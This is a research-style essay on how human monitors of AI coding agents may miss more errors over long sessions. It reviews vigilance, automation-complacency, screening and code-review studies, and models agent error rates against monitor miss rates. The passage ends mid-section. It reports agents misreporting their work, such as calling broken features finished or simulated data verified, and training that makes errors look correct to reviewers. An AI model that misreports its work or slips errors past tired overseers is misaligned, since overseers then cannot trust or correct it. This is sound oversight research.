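Vigilance researchers distinguish sensory tasks, such as spotting a brighter flash, from symbolic or cognitive tasks, which use words or numbers. Reading an agent's commands is a symbolic task. The command to delete a test database may differ from the command to delete the live one by a single word, which is easy to see for anyone who looks and knows what it means.

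Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed a symbolic task that avoids several problems with earlier ones (*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*). They asked people to imagine being cybersecurity officers watching a network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, each representing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but the numbers varied enough that any single one could be misleading. The best strategy was to estimate the average of the four and press a key if it was above some cutoff. One display in five showed malicious activity, and the task lasted twelve minutes.

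The hit rate of the 180 people in the analysis fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, a change indistinguishable from zero. Gyles and colleagues fitted a model to the data and found small changes that partly offset each other. People lapsed on about 7% of displays at the end, up from 5% at the start, and when they guessed during a lapse, they were less likely to guess that the activity was malicious. But they also estimated the averages more accurately, perhaps through practice or because they took in more of the four numbers. People rated the mental effort at about 80 out of 100, so a task can feel exhausting without a visible decline in detection.

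The criterion did not become stricter either, unlike in most sensory studies. Gyles and colleagues suggest that it was easy to hold steady because the instructions told people that normal activity was generally below 500, a number easier to remember than the brightness of a flash. If this is right, giving an engineer an explicit rule, such as "stop any command that touches the production database", should prevent some of the drift seen when people judge by a general sense of risk.

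Other symbolic tasks have produced very different results. When Claypoole and colleagues had people compare pairs of digits, the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Warm and colleagues found that detection declined over time when people looked for digits that differed by no more than one, but improved when the digits also had to add up to a number between 4 and 14. Another group could not reproduce the improvement. People did become stricter in Thomson's word task, which was also symbolic.

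How often signals appeared may explain part of the difference. Signals made up 20% of events in the study by Gyles and colleagues, 10% or less in Warm's and 2% or less in Claypoole's. Dangerous requests from a good agent are probably even rarer, so the nearly flat result could be too reassuring.

The 1995 meta-analysis is also of limited help. Weighting its group averages by the number of conditions gives an effect of about 0.69 for sensory tasks and 0.52 for symbolic ones. (Together these averages imply about 0.64, so the published overall figure of 0.71 presumably uses a different weighting.) Only eight conditions combined symbolic material with a standard held in memory, the combination closest to the engineer's job. Their average effect was about 0.77, but measured sensitivity is particularly doubtful in such tasks. As Gyles and colleagues point out, nobody sees the digits 3 and 4 as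 partly differing by one and partly not. Mistakes on such a simple rule are more likely to be blunders or guesses, which the formula for *d*′ was not designed to handle.

Studies of tasks closer to real monitoring also give mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading that found no fall in sensitivity over time, and suggest that the high stakes may have helped. They also report that people do better when they control the pace. An engineer can usually spend as long as necessary on a command, whereas the participants in the network task had a second and a half. That advantage shrinks if the agent has to wait for the engineer's response, because careful reading then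 delays the work.

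## Do people who supervise automated systems and AI agents show the same decline?

People who supervise automated systems often catch fewer failures as a session goes on, especially when they have other work to do at the same time. But an analysis of more than a million breast-screening examinations found no decline in detection as readers worked through a batch. The only published measurement of this kind for AI agents seems to be a test by Anthropic, in which people caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early on and about 5% after more than fifty permission prompts. Nobody appears to have measured how detection changes over hours of supervising an agent.

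Supervising an automated system differs from watching Mackworth's clock because the system normally handles problems by itself. The supervisor has to notice when it doesn't, usually while doing something else.

### Watching a machine that nearly always works

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether automation with constant reliability makes people careless. Participants in a simulated cockpit supervised an automated system that sometimes failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures. The researchers called this complacency, and psychologists now use "automation complacency" to mean checking an automated system less closely than its record warrants.

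When monitoring was the only task, however, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. People with several tasks had apparently shifted their attention away from the one that seemed to need no supervision.

Molloy and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in 30 minutes. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on a simple task and on a complex one that they did alongside other work. People who only monitored the complex system noticed the failure equally often in both periods. This setup is a good model of an agent that behaves well for hours and then goes wrong. However, each participant supplied only one yes-or-no result, so small differences between the groups would be hard to detect.

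Most engineers do other work while an agent runs, such as answering messages, and some supervise five agents at once. Checking even one agent's code may divide their attention. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of developers who were trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the amount of code. It attributes this to developers having to follow the code while also comparing the AI's output with their own understanding of the code. The experiment did not examine whether this workload grows during a session.

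If complacency comes from moving attention elsewhere, giving people a reason to check the automation again should reduce it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the division of work between person and machine changed during the session. Monitoring improved whether the changes were based on a model of the operator or on the operator's actual performance.

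Researchers who measure only one thing can also miss a decline when people are multitasking. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people follow a moving target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. How performance changed depended on the measure and on how quickly the signals came. The study involved no automation, but researchers who measured only response time could easily miss a decline in an engineer who still answers every request promptly but reads each one less carefully.

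Automated cars are a partial exception to the rule that people do well when they have only one job. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car, with no other task. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and took longer to react. They also found the job demanding and stressful. It may have been closer to a classic vigilance task than the cockpit experiments were, since the drivers had to keep judging similar scenes for small signs of danger.

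### Two hours with four drones

Approving an agent's actions means judging a stream of proposals, most of them good. In one simulation, 131 students did similar work for two hours while four drones flew automatic routes. In the harder of their two main tasks, software marked the tanks it had classified as enemy in a photograph, and the student authorised or refused a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape. In the easier task, the student confirmed or corrected the software's count of green diamonds on a map.

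The two tasks together required about one decision a minute, roughly the pace of an engineer who handles 400 requests in eight hours. The software was right 87% of the time for half of the students and 60% of the time for the others. The table shows how much accuracy differed from its level in the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations.

| Minutes into the session | Tanks, software 87% right | Tanks, software 60% right | Diamonds, software 87% right | Diamonds, software 60% right |
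|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.37 | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 | −0.81 | −1.05 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 | +0.18 | −0.39 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.28 | +0.11 |

Students with the less reliable software started getting worse at judging tanks 45 minutes into the session, and the decline continued for an hour. In laboratory studies, the decline is usually complete within the first 45 minutes. Performance at counting diamonds showed no lasting decline.

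Differences in the difficulty of the images probably caused some of these changes. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind. Both groups became worse at counting diamonds between 15 and 30 minutes, recovered, and became worse again between 45 and 60 minutes, which looks more like two batches of difficult images than two bouts of tiredness. Difficult images may also explain the decline in performance on tanks between 75 and 90 minutes, which was almost the same in both groups.

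The students' accuracy returned to its starting level in the last quarter of an hour, when they could see on a map that the drones were reaching the ends of their routes. They had not rested, and knowing that the session was nearly over should not have restored a worn-out ability to tell the tanks apart. The earlier decline was therefore probably due at least partly to falling effort.

The steeper decline with unreliable software can be consistent with the research on complacency, because accuracy is a misleading measure of attention here. A student who stopped looking and confirmed every recommendation would still be right 87% of the time with the better software, compared with 60% with the worse. The same loss of attention therefore lowers accuracy more when the software is poor. A supervisor's inattention can likewise go unnoticed when an AI agent is reliable, because nearly everything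 the supervisor approves without reading turns out to be fine.

On the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, even when it was usually right, and by the end they were overruling it too often. In most laboratory studies of vigilance, people become less willing to raise an alarm. The drone results suggest that a tired supervisor may instead interfere more than is useful, although the students also let more images expire without a decision after the first 45 minutes.

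### Rare targets and breast screening

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started looking. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with people who searched cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

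The effect also occurs among experts doing their own job. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same mammograms in a set in which half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Researchers who plant an error in every third command to save time will therefore probably underestimate the share of errors a supervisor misses in real work. The effect can also look like fatigue, because people miss more targets as they learn during a session how rare the targets are.

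Breast screening also provides the largest test of whether detection declines in real work. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually as part of a batch. In a trial published in JAMA in 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues changed the reading order at 46 screening centres over a year, covering nearly 1.2 million women. In one group of batches, both readers followed the same order, so a decline in attention would affect the same women in both readings. In the other group, they worked in opposite orders, so one reader saw first the women the other saw last. The readers found cancer in 0.87% of women in the first group and 0.88% in the second, a difference well within chance.

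The trial is weaker evidence against a decline than its size suggests. Suppose that a reader misses 20% of cancers at the start of a batch and 30% at the end, and that a cancer goes undetected only if both readers miss it. Then 6.3% of cancers would go undetected if both readers worked in the same order, and 6.2% if they worked in opposite orders. Among the roughly 5,500 women with cancer in each group, reversing the order would prevent about nine missed diagnoses. Chance could easily hide a difference that small. The trial shows that reversing the order has little benefit, which could be true even if every reader got noticeably worse during a batch.

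In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested for the decline directly in a later analysis, published in PNAS, of how the trial's 360 readers performed as they worked through their batches. The readers recalled fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught, which means that their judgement improved. They also read faster.

An engineer would probably do less well. The readers were specialists with years of practice at the task, and half of the batches contained 35 women or fewer, which gave them natural stopping points. But an engineer shares some of their other advantages, such as control over the pace and an understanding of how much harm a miss could do. The rarity of cancer seems to have affected these readers' performance much more than how long they had been reading.

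### Approving an agent's commands

The most direct evidence about supervising an agent comes from Anthropic's account of its new default for Claude Code. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to review permission prompts and planted dangerous commands in some of them. The testers caught 13.6% of those commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% near the start of a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

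That is a large relative decline, but it has a limited effect on safety. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, testers would approve about 830 when they had just started and about 950 later, an increase of only about 14%. Even if breaks or shorter sessions had kept the testers as accurate as they were at the start, they would still have approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands.

The testers may have declined because they got tired or because they learned from the first 50 prompts that most commands were harmless. Anthropic did not report how often they refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether they became less willing to object or stopped reading. It also did not explain how it determined each command's position. If the people who saw more than 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest, the later figure would reflect careless testers rather than a decline in the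 same people.

The measurement also counts prompts instead of time. Fifty prompts would take about eight minutes at ten seconds each, but an engineer who handles 400 requests over eight hours would reach the fiftieth after an hour. The result fits the view that requests wear people down, but the test did not separate the effect of the number of requests from that of the hours worked. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing human approval with its own classifier. The testers also had nothing to lose from a deleted database, so they were probably less careful than its owners would be.

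People did much better in a browser game about approving an agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 games. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them. Players worked under time pressure but knew it was a test. The gap between this result and the 13.6% in Anthropic's test could be due to how common the threats were, but the commands and the people also differed.

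At about ten decisions, each game was too short to show a decline, but the results show how much misses can depend on a few inattentive people. Players missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 7% of players approved every command they saw. If those players saw as many of these destructive commands as everyone else, they made more than half of the misses, and the others missed only about 5%. Catching every threat was not always a sign of good judgement. About 35% of players did so, but only 21% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

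In real use, people are refusing fewer requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company reported 97% in August. This could be a sign of growing approval fatigue, or it could mean that newer models asked for fewer things worth refusing or that more cautious users had switched to other settings.

### Reviewing finished work

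Supervisors who review an agent's finished work have more time to think, but they can still miss most of its errors. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a defect that made the visible tests fail, and one with a hidden defect that those tests didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

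For example, one function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 cases in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between rounds they saw the results of their first three tasks, which may have helped, as may practice. One participant had been confident about all three, learned that one was wrong, and became suspicious of the rest. Participants' physiological arousal, measured by smartwatch, fell gradually over the session even though they caught more defects in the second round.

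None of this shows whether supervising an agent is tiring. The experiment did not vary how long people had been working, and the benefit of feedback and practice might have outweighed any fatigue. The tasks with hidden defects averaged about eight minutes each, so the whole set probably took less than an hour. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed one 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time.

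Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise what the evidence showed. The detection rate nearly doubled in the second round, although participants were no more likely to carry out extra checks than in the first. The improvement came from better interpretation and perhaps better-chosen tests, so an automatic count of each supervisor's checks would have shown almost no change.

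Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had missed something. Participants left a hidden defect unresolved in 43 cases, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were better at judging how thoroughly they had looked, at least relative to their own usual standard. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on the cases in which they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes when they didn't. A supervisor who starts spending half as long as usual on each review may therefore be missing more, even if they still feel confident.

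More skilled Python programmers also resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so knowing how to write code seems to have prepared people to check it better than practice at delegating did.

The experiment also tested whether seeing an agent fail makes people more careful. Immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The researchers suggest that a visible failure restores attention only briefly and that one success may undo the effect.

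If a visible failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 38.9%, the rate at which participants resolved the hidden defect when they met it before any visible failure in the same round. Instead, it fell to 9.1%. A correct answer straight after a repair may be especially reassuring, but the low figure is at least as likely to be due to chance, since it comes from six people. Overall, participants resolved the defect about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (38.9%).

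Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a different kind of agent, one that browses the web to answer questions and complete errands. They ran three experiments with 12 people in each. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once, and many of the results were still wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve price comparisons for aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the order and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

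The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had taken a reasonable approach. In the last experiment, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

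These experiments had too few participants to establish how large the effects are, and they did not measure whether people became less accurate during the session. But faster review combined with misplaced confidence could be dangerous in long sessions, because supervisors who feel they are coping well have little reason to take a break.

### How supervision changes with experience

In the usage data from Anthropic described earlier, full auto-approval rises with experience from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns. These figures compare sessions at different stages of a person's experience, not the beginning and end of one session. If tiredness caused the change, it should largely disappear overnight. A gradual change over hundreds of sessions is more likely to reflect trust, skill, or the time it takes to find the right settings. Claude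 Code required approval for every action by default during this period, so some users may have wanted more automation from the beginning.

The experienced users may also have been unusually willing to delegate even as beginners. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to use Claude Code heavily, starting about five sessions a day, including weekends.

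How often people interrupt an AI agent does not necessarily show how well they supervise it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

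Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so it could plot users' approvals and interruptions for each hour of a session. This would show whether users' behaviour changes during a session, but testing whether their ability to detect errors changes would require planting errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so there is plenty of supervision to study.

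An automated monitor now reviews actions by default, so fewer of those hours involve a constant stream of prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The testers who clicked through more than fifty prompts are therefore becoming less typical. Supervision now more closely resembles the cockpit experiments, in which people had to notice a rare machine failure while busy with other work.

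## Do the two failures make each other worse?

If an agent makes more errors as a session goes on and its monitor misses a larger share of them, the number that get through grows faster than it would from either decline alone, because the two rates multiply. It is unknown whether each decline also speeds up the other. Searches found no study that measured both in the same sessions. There are plausible effects in both directions, and which is stronger probably depends on how many errors the monitor still catches.

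### Multiplying the two rates

Let *λ*(*t*) be the number of errors the agent makes per hour at time *t*, and *m*(*t*) the monitor's miss rate at that time. Unlike the hazard rate, *λ* counts every error and not just the first. Over a session of *T* hours, the expected number of undetected errors is

∫₀ᵀ *λ*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that over eight hours *λ* rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.75 errors an hour and *m* from 10% to 30%.

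| | Errors made | Average miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rate rises | 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Only the agent's error rate rises | 4 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Only the monitor's miss rate rises | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Both rise | 4 | 20% | 0.87 |

Four errors at a miss rate of 20% would leave 0.80 undetected. The other 0.07 comes from timing, since the agent makes most of its errors in the late hours, when the monitor misses the most. The higher average error count and miss rate therefore account for 0.60 of the total increase of 0.67, and timing accounts for only 0.07. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one goes undetected rises from 18% to 58%.

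The timing of the monitor's lapses would matter little even if a company could control it. If the monitor were at their worst in the morning and at their best in the evening, 0.73 errors would get through instead of 0.87. Holding the miss rate at 10% all day would reduce the number to 0.40.

The steady rise in the miss rate also differs from the laboratory curve, in which most of the decline comes early. If the miss rate climbed from 10% to 30% in the first half hour and then stayed there, 1.19 errors would get through, and timing would account for only 0.01 of them.

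### Errors that are hard for both

The formula treats all errors made at a given hour as equally easy to miss. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, showed what this leaves out. They studied software that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a human reader. If the software and the reader look separately, the chance that both overlook a cancer is

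P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader, and zero if the two fail independently. It can also be negative if the software is especially good at finding the cancers readers tend to overlook, and such software could be very useful even if it did much worse on the rest. Strigini and colleagues warned that it was unclear how feasible estimating the covariance would be.

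For an agent and its monitor, the term could be large, because both may rely on the same summary. Suppose that compaction drops a rule from the summary in a fifth of sessions. The agent breaks the rule in 40% of those sessions, the rate that Chen measured when a summary had lost the rule, and never breaks it in the others. The monitor misses 90% of violations when the rule is absent from the summary and 10% when it is there. All of these figures except the 40% are assumed. A test with violations planted in every session would give an average miss rate of 26%. The agent breaks the rule in 8% of sessions, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 2.1% of sessions with an undetected violation. The true rate in this example is 7.2%, more than three times as high, because the agent breaks the rule only in the sessions where the monitor is most likely to miss it.

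The agent's own account of its work could have a similar effect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Faulty code and inaccurate reports about the work occurred in the same session 1.20 times as often as expected by chance. If the link is real, monitors get less reliable information when the code is faulty, which is when they most need accurate reports. But when an agent reports a broken feature as finished, that single mistake often counts as both kinds of failure, which could explain some or all of the association.

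Training may add to the correlation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are the kind that reviewers are unlikely to catch. This argument is about research and does not rest on measurements of agents at work. It would also apply from the first minute of a session, so it gives no reason to expect late errors to be harder to spot than early ones.

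### How one decline could feed the other

An error that the monitor misses stays in the agent's context, where later steps can build on it. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents kept and reused the mistaken belief or plan. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so they could not count the runs in which an agent recovered.

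A simple model shows when such leftover errors matter. Suppose that the agent starts at 0.25 errors an hour, that each undetected error adds *b* errors an hour for the rest of the session, and that the miss rate stays at *m*. After *T* hours, the expected number of undetected errors is

(0.25/*b*) × (e^(*bmT*) − 1).

Let *b* also be 0.25, so that one leftover error doubles the original rate. If the monitor is careful and misses 10% of errors, 0.22 errors get through in eight hours, about a tenth more than the 0.20 that would get through if leftover errors did no further harm. If the monitor is less careful and misses 30%, the feedback raises the number from 0.60 to 0.82, an increase of more than a third.

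Unused evidence also gives a person more chances to catch an error, which the integral leaves out by treating every miss as final. An engineer who overlooks a wrong assumption at step 40 may catch it at step 60, when a test result contradicts it. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied included no people, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

Fatigue could also lead engineers to give the agent worse instructions. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, who often associated their less attentive moments with short or vague prompts. Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of the problems in their sessions to ambiguous or incomplete instructions. Together these findings suggest that a tired engineer might cause errors as well as miss them. Researchers could easily check session logs to see whether prompts become vaguer as the hours pass, although a short prompt can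 simply be efficient.

The agent might respond to a tired user in other ways too. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether its output becomes more confident, easier to skim or denser as the user shows more signs of fatigue. A correlation would not prove that the agent was adapting to the user, since its style could change with the length of the context alone.

A long history may be harder for both the model and the person monitoring it to follow. Models can make more errors when their context contains more material that is easy to confuse. In the first experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the twelve participants found the agent's record of its work verbose, repetitive or hard to make sense of. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Summaries are quicker to read, but a summary of the overall process can hide a mistake in how the agent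 carried out one step.

Evidence from automated monitors is mixed. According to *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods for finding the decisive error in a failed run were right 35–50% of the time on short runs and less than 15% of the time on long ones. The paper's own method was right just over 20% of the time on the longest runs. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a random guess is right 10% of the time in a 10-step run and 1% of the time in a 100-step run. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) asked models the easier question of whether a run had succeeded, and found that they tended to do better on longer runs. It may be much easier to tell that a long run has gone wrong than to tell where. If the same is true of people, a long history would harm human monitors more when they approve individual steps than when they judge the finished result.

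### More errors can make a monitor more careful

People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so a monitor might catch a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent gets worse. This would reduce the harm but probably not cancel it. In the experiment in which people searched images for tools, searchers still missed about twelve times as many tools per image when tools were fifty times as common.

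Monitors can also respond only to errors they notice. Suppose an agent's errors triple from one an hour to three. A monitor who catches 80% of them will go from noticing one every 75 minutes to one every 25, and will probably become suspicious. A monitor who catches 5%, like Anthropic's testers after more than fifty prompts, will go from noticing one every 20 hours to one about every seven, and may see nothing unusual all day. Monitors who already catch most errors are therefore the most likely to become more alert, but leftover errors do the most harm under monitors who catch few. Two sessions that begin alike could end very differently, depending on whether the monitor notices the first few errors.

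It is uncertain how strong this alerting effect is with AI agents. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but the experiment that followed found no overall improvement in detection after a visible failure. Someone also has to correct visible errors and check the corrections, which could tire the monitor further.

### When sending more for review lets more danger through

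Turan's simulation (June 2026) models a different link, in which the system that decides what to send for review also tires the reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 as dangerous and 42 as safe. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated human reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, *ℓ*, exceeds a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

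*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Turan then varied the cutoff score to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

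With a capacity of 50, sending everything lets 39% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 22% for the best selection. The benefit depends on how well the scoring model tells dangerous actions from safe ones. Turan's figures imply that the best selection held back roughly 30 of the 42 safe actions and only a handful of the dangerous ones. If the system had sent a random 72% of actions instead, about 41% of the dangerous ones would have got through. That is slightly more than with sending everything, because unreviewed actions always get through, while even an exhausted reviewer in this simulation catches one dangerous action in five.

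Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve's starting point is very optimistic, since a fresh reviewer in the simulation never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The curve's shape also matters. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who assumed in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that people warm up before they tire. In one of their example curves, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then declines towards 50%. A reviewer like that could also get too little to review. The breast-screening readers' judgement improved as they worked through a batch, so a system would have no reason to hold anything back from them, at least up to the length of a normal batch.

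The simulation covers only half of the joint problem, because the agent's proposals don't become more dangerous as the session goes on. If they did, the dangerous actions would cluster at the end of the queue, where the reviewer is least reliable. Sending every proposal to the reviewer would then let even more dangerous actions through.

### Why session logs can't settle the question

Logs of real work cover both an agent and a person, but they mostly record the errors that the person noticed. The rate of noticed errors, *λ* × (1 − *m*), can stay the same while undetected errors increase. Suppose that an agent goes from one error an hour to two while its monitor's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. The log will show 0.8 noticed errors an hour both before and after, but undetected errors will have risen sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 an hour.

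Comparisons between groups of users have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 problems per turn when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line. Agents may make fewer errors on the command line, or developers who delegate more there may notice fewer of them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. Developers kept 65% of the agent's output when it wrote nearly all the code they finally saved to the project, and 56% when they and the agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better output or less scrutiny. Their security scan suggests less scrutiny, because it flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.15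 in the jointly written code. But the two kinds of code may have come from different kinds of project.

The same problem arises over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell during the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if the code improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

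A security scan like the one Baumann and colleagues used could provide better evidence from existing logs. Researchers could scan each change when the agent writes it and again when the developer saves it to the project. The number of flaws in the first scan would measure the agent's error rate, and the share still present in the second would approximate the developer's miss rate. Plotting both by hour would show whether they rise together. The scan would cover only one class of error. The estimated miss rate would also probably be too low, because developers sometimes delete flawed code for unrelated reasons.

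### An experiment that could decide

A controlled experiment would test both rested and tired monitors on agents early and late in a session. The agent would start the same piece of work at either step 40 or step 400, with the full history up to that point. The monitors would be either rested or three hours into approving requests. The tired monitors should have spent those hours on an unrelated session. Otherwise they would know more about the agent's work than the rested monitors, and that knowledge could hide the effect of fatigue.

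Researchers would plant the same errors in all four combinations and keep them as rare as in real work. They would also record false alarms and the agent's own errors, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Suppose that the agent's error rate is 1% per step early in the session and 3% late, and that the miss rate is 10% for fresh monitors and 30% for tired ones. If neither decline affects the other, the shares of steps with an undetected error should be:

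| | Fresh monitor | Tired monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Late in the session | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A figure clearly above 0.9% in the last cell would mean that the declines reinforce each other, and one clearly below would mean that they partly offset each other. Researchers would need to compare ratios rather than differences. Going from early to late adds 0.2 percentage points with a fresh monitor and 0.6 with a tired one, but this larger increase is what we would expect if the two effects simply multiplied, without reinforcing each other.

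The experiment would need two versions to identify the cause. In the first, monitors would judge recordings, so they could not affect the agent's behaviour. This would show whether a long history is especially hard for tired people to check. In the second, monitors would supervise a live agent, and researchers would compare how many errors the agent made under fresh and tired monitors. If missed errors lead to more errors, the agent should make fewer under fresh monitors.

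The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose monitors miss 20% of planted errors when they are fresh and the session is new, 30% when only one of those conditions changes, and 60% when both do. If the two effects multiplied, the last figure would be 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 900 planted errors in each combination, or about 3,500 in total. With one error in every hundred requests and two hundred requests per person, that would take about 1,800 people. That is fifty times the number in *Looks Fine to Me*, but less than twice the number Anthropic has already paid to review permission prompts.

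## Breaks, shift limits and rotation for human monitors

Short breaks can undo much of the decline in performance on simple watching tasks, but they have done little for people making harder judgements. European rules limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes at the screen, yet in a four-month field study longer sessions hurt detection only when bags came through quickly. Nobody seems to have tested breaks, shift limits or rotation on people who supervise AI agents, so any schedule for them has to be based on evidence from other jobs.

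Each of these measures has a drawback, because while the engineer rests, the agent has to stop, continue unmonitored, or work under someone who knows less about the session.

### What a rest restores

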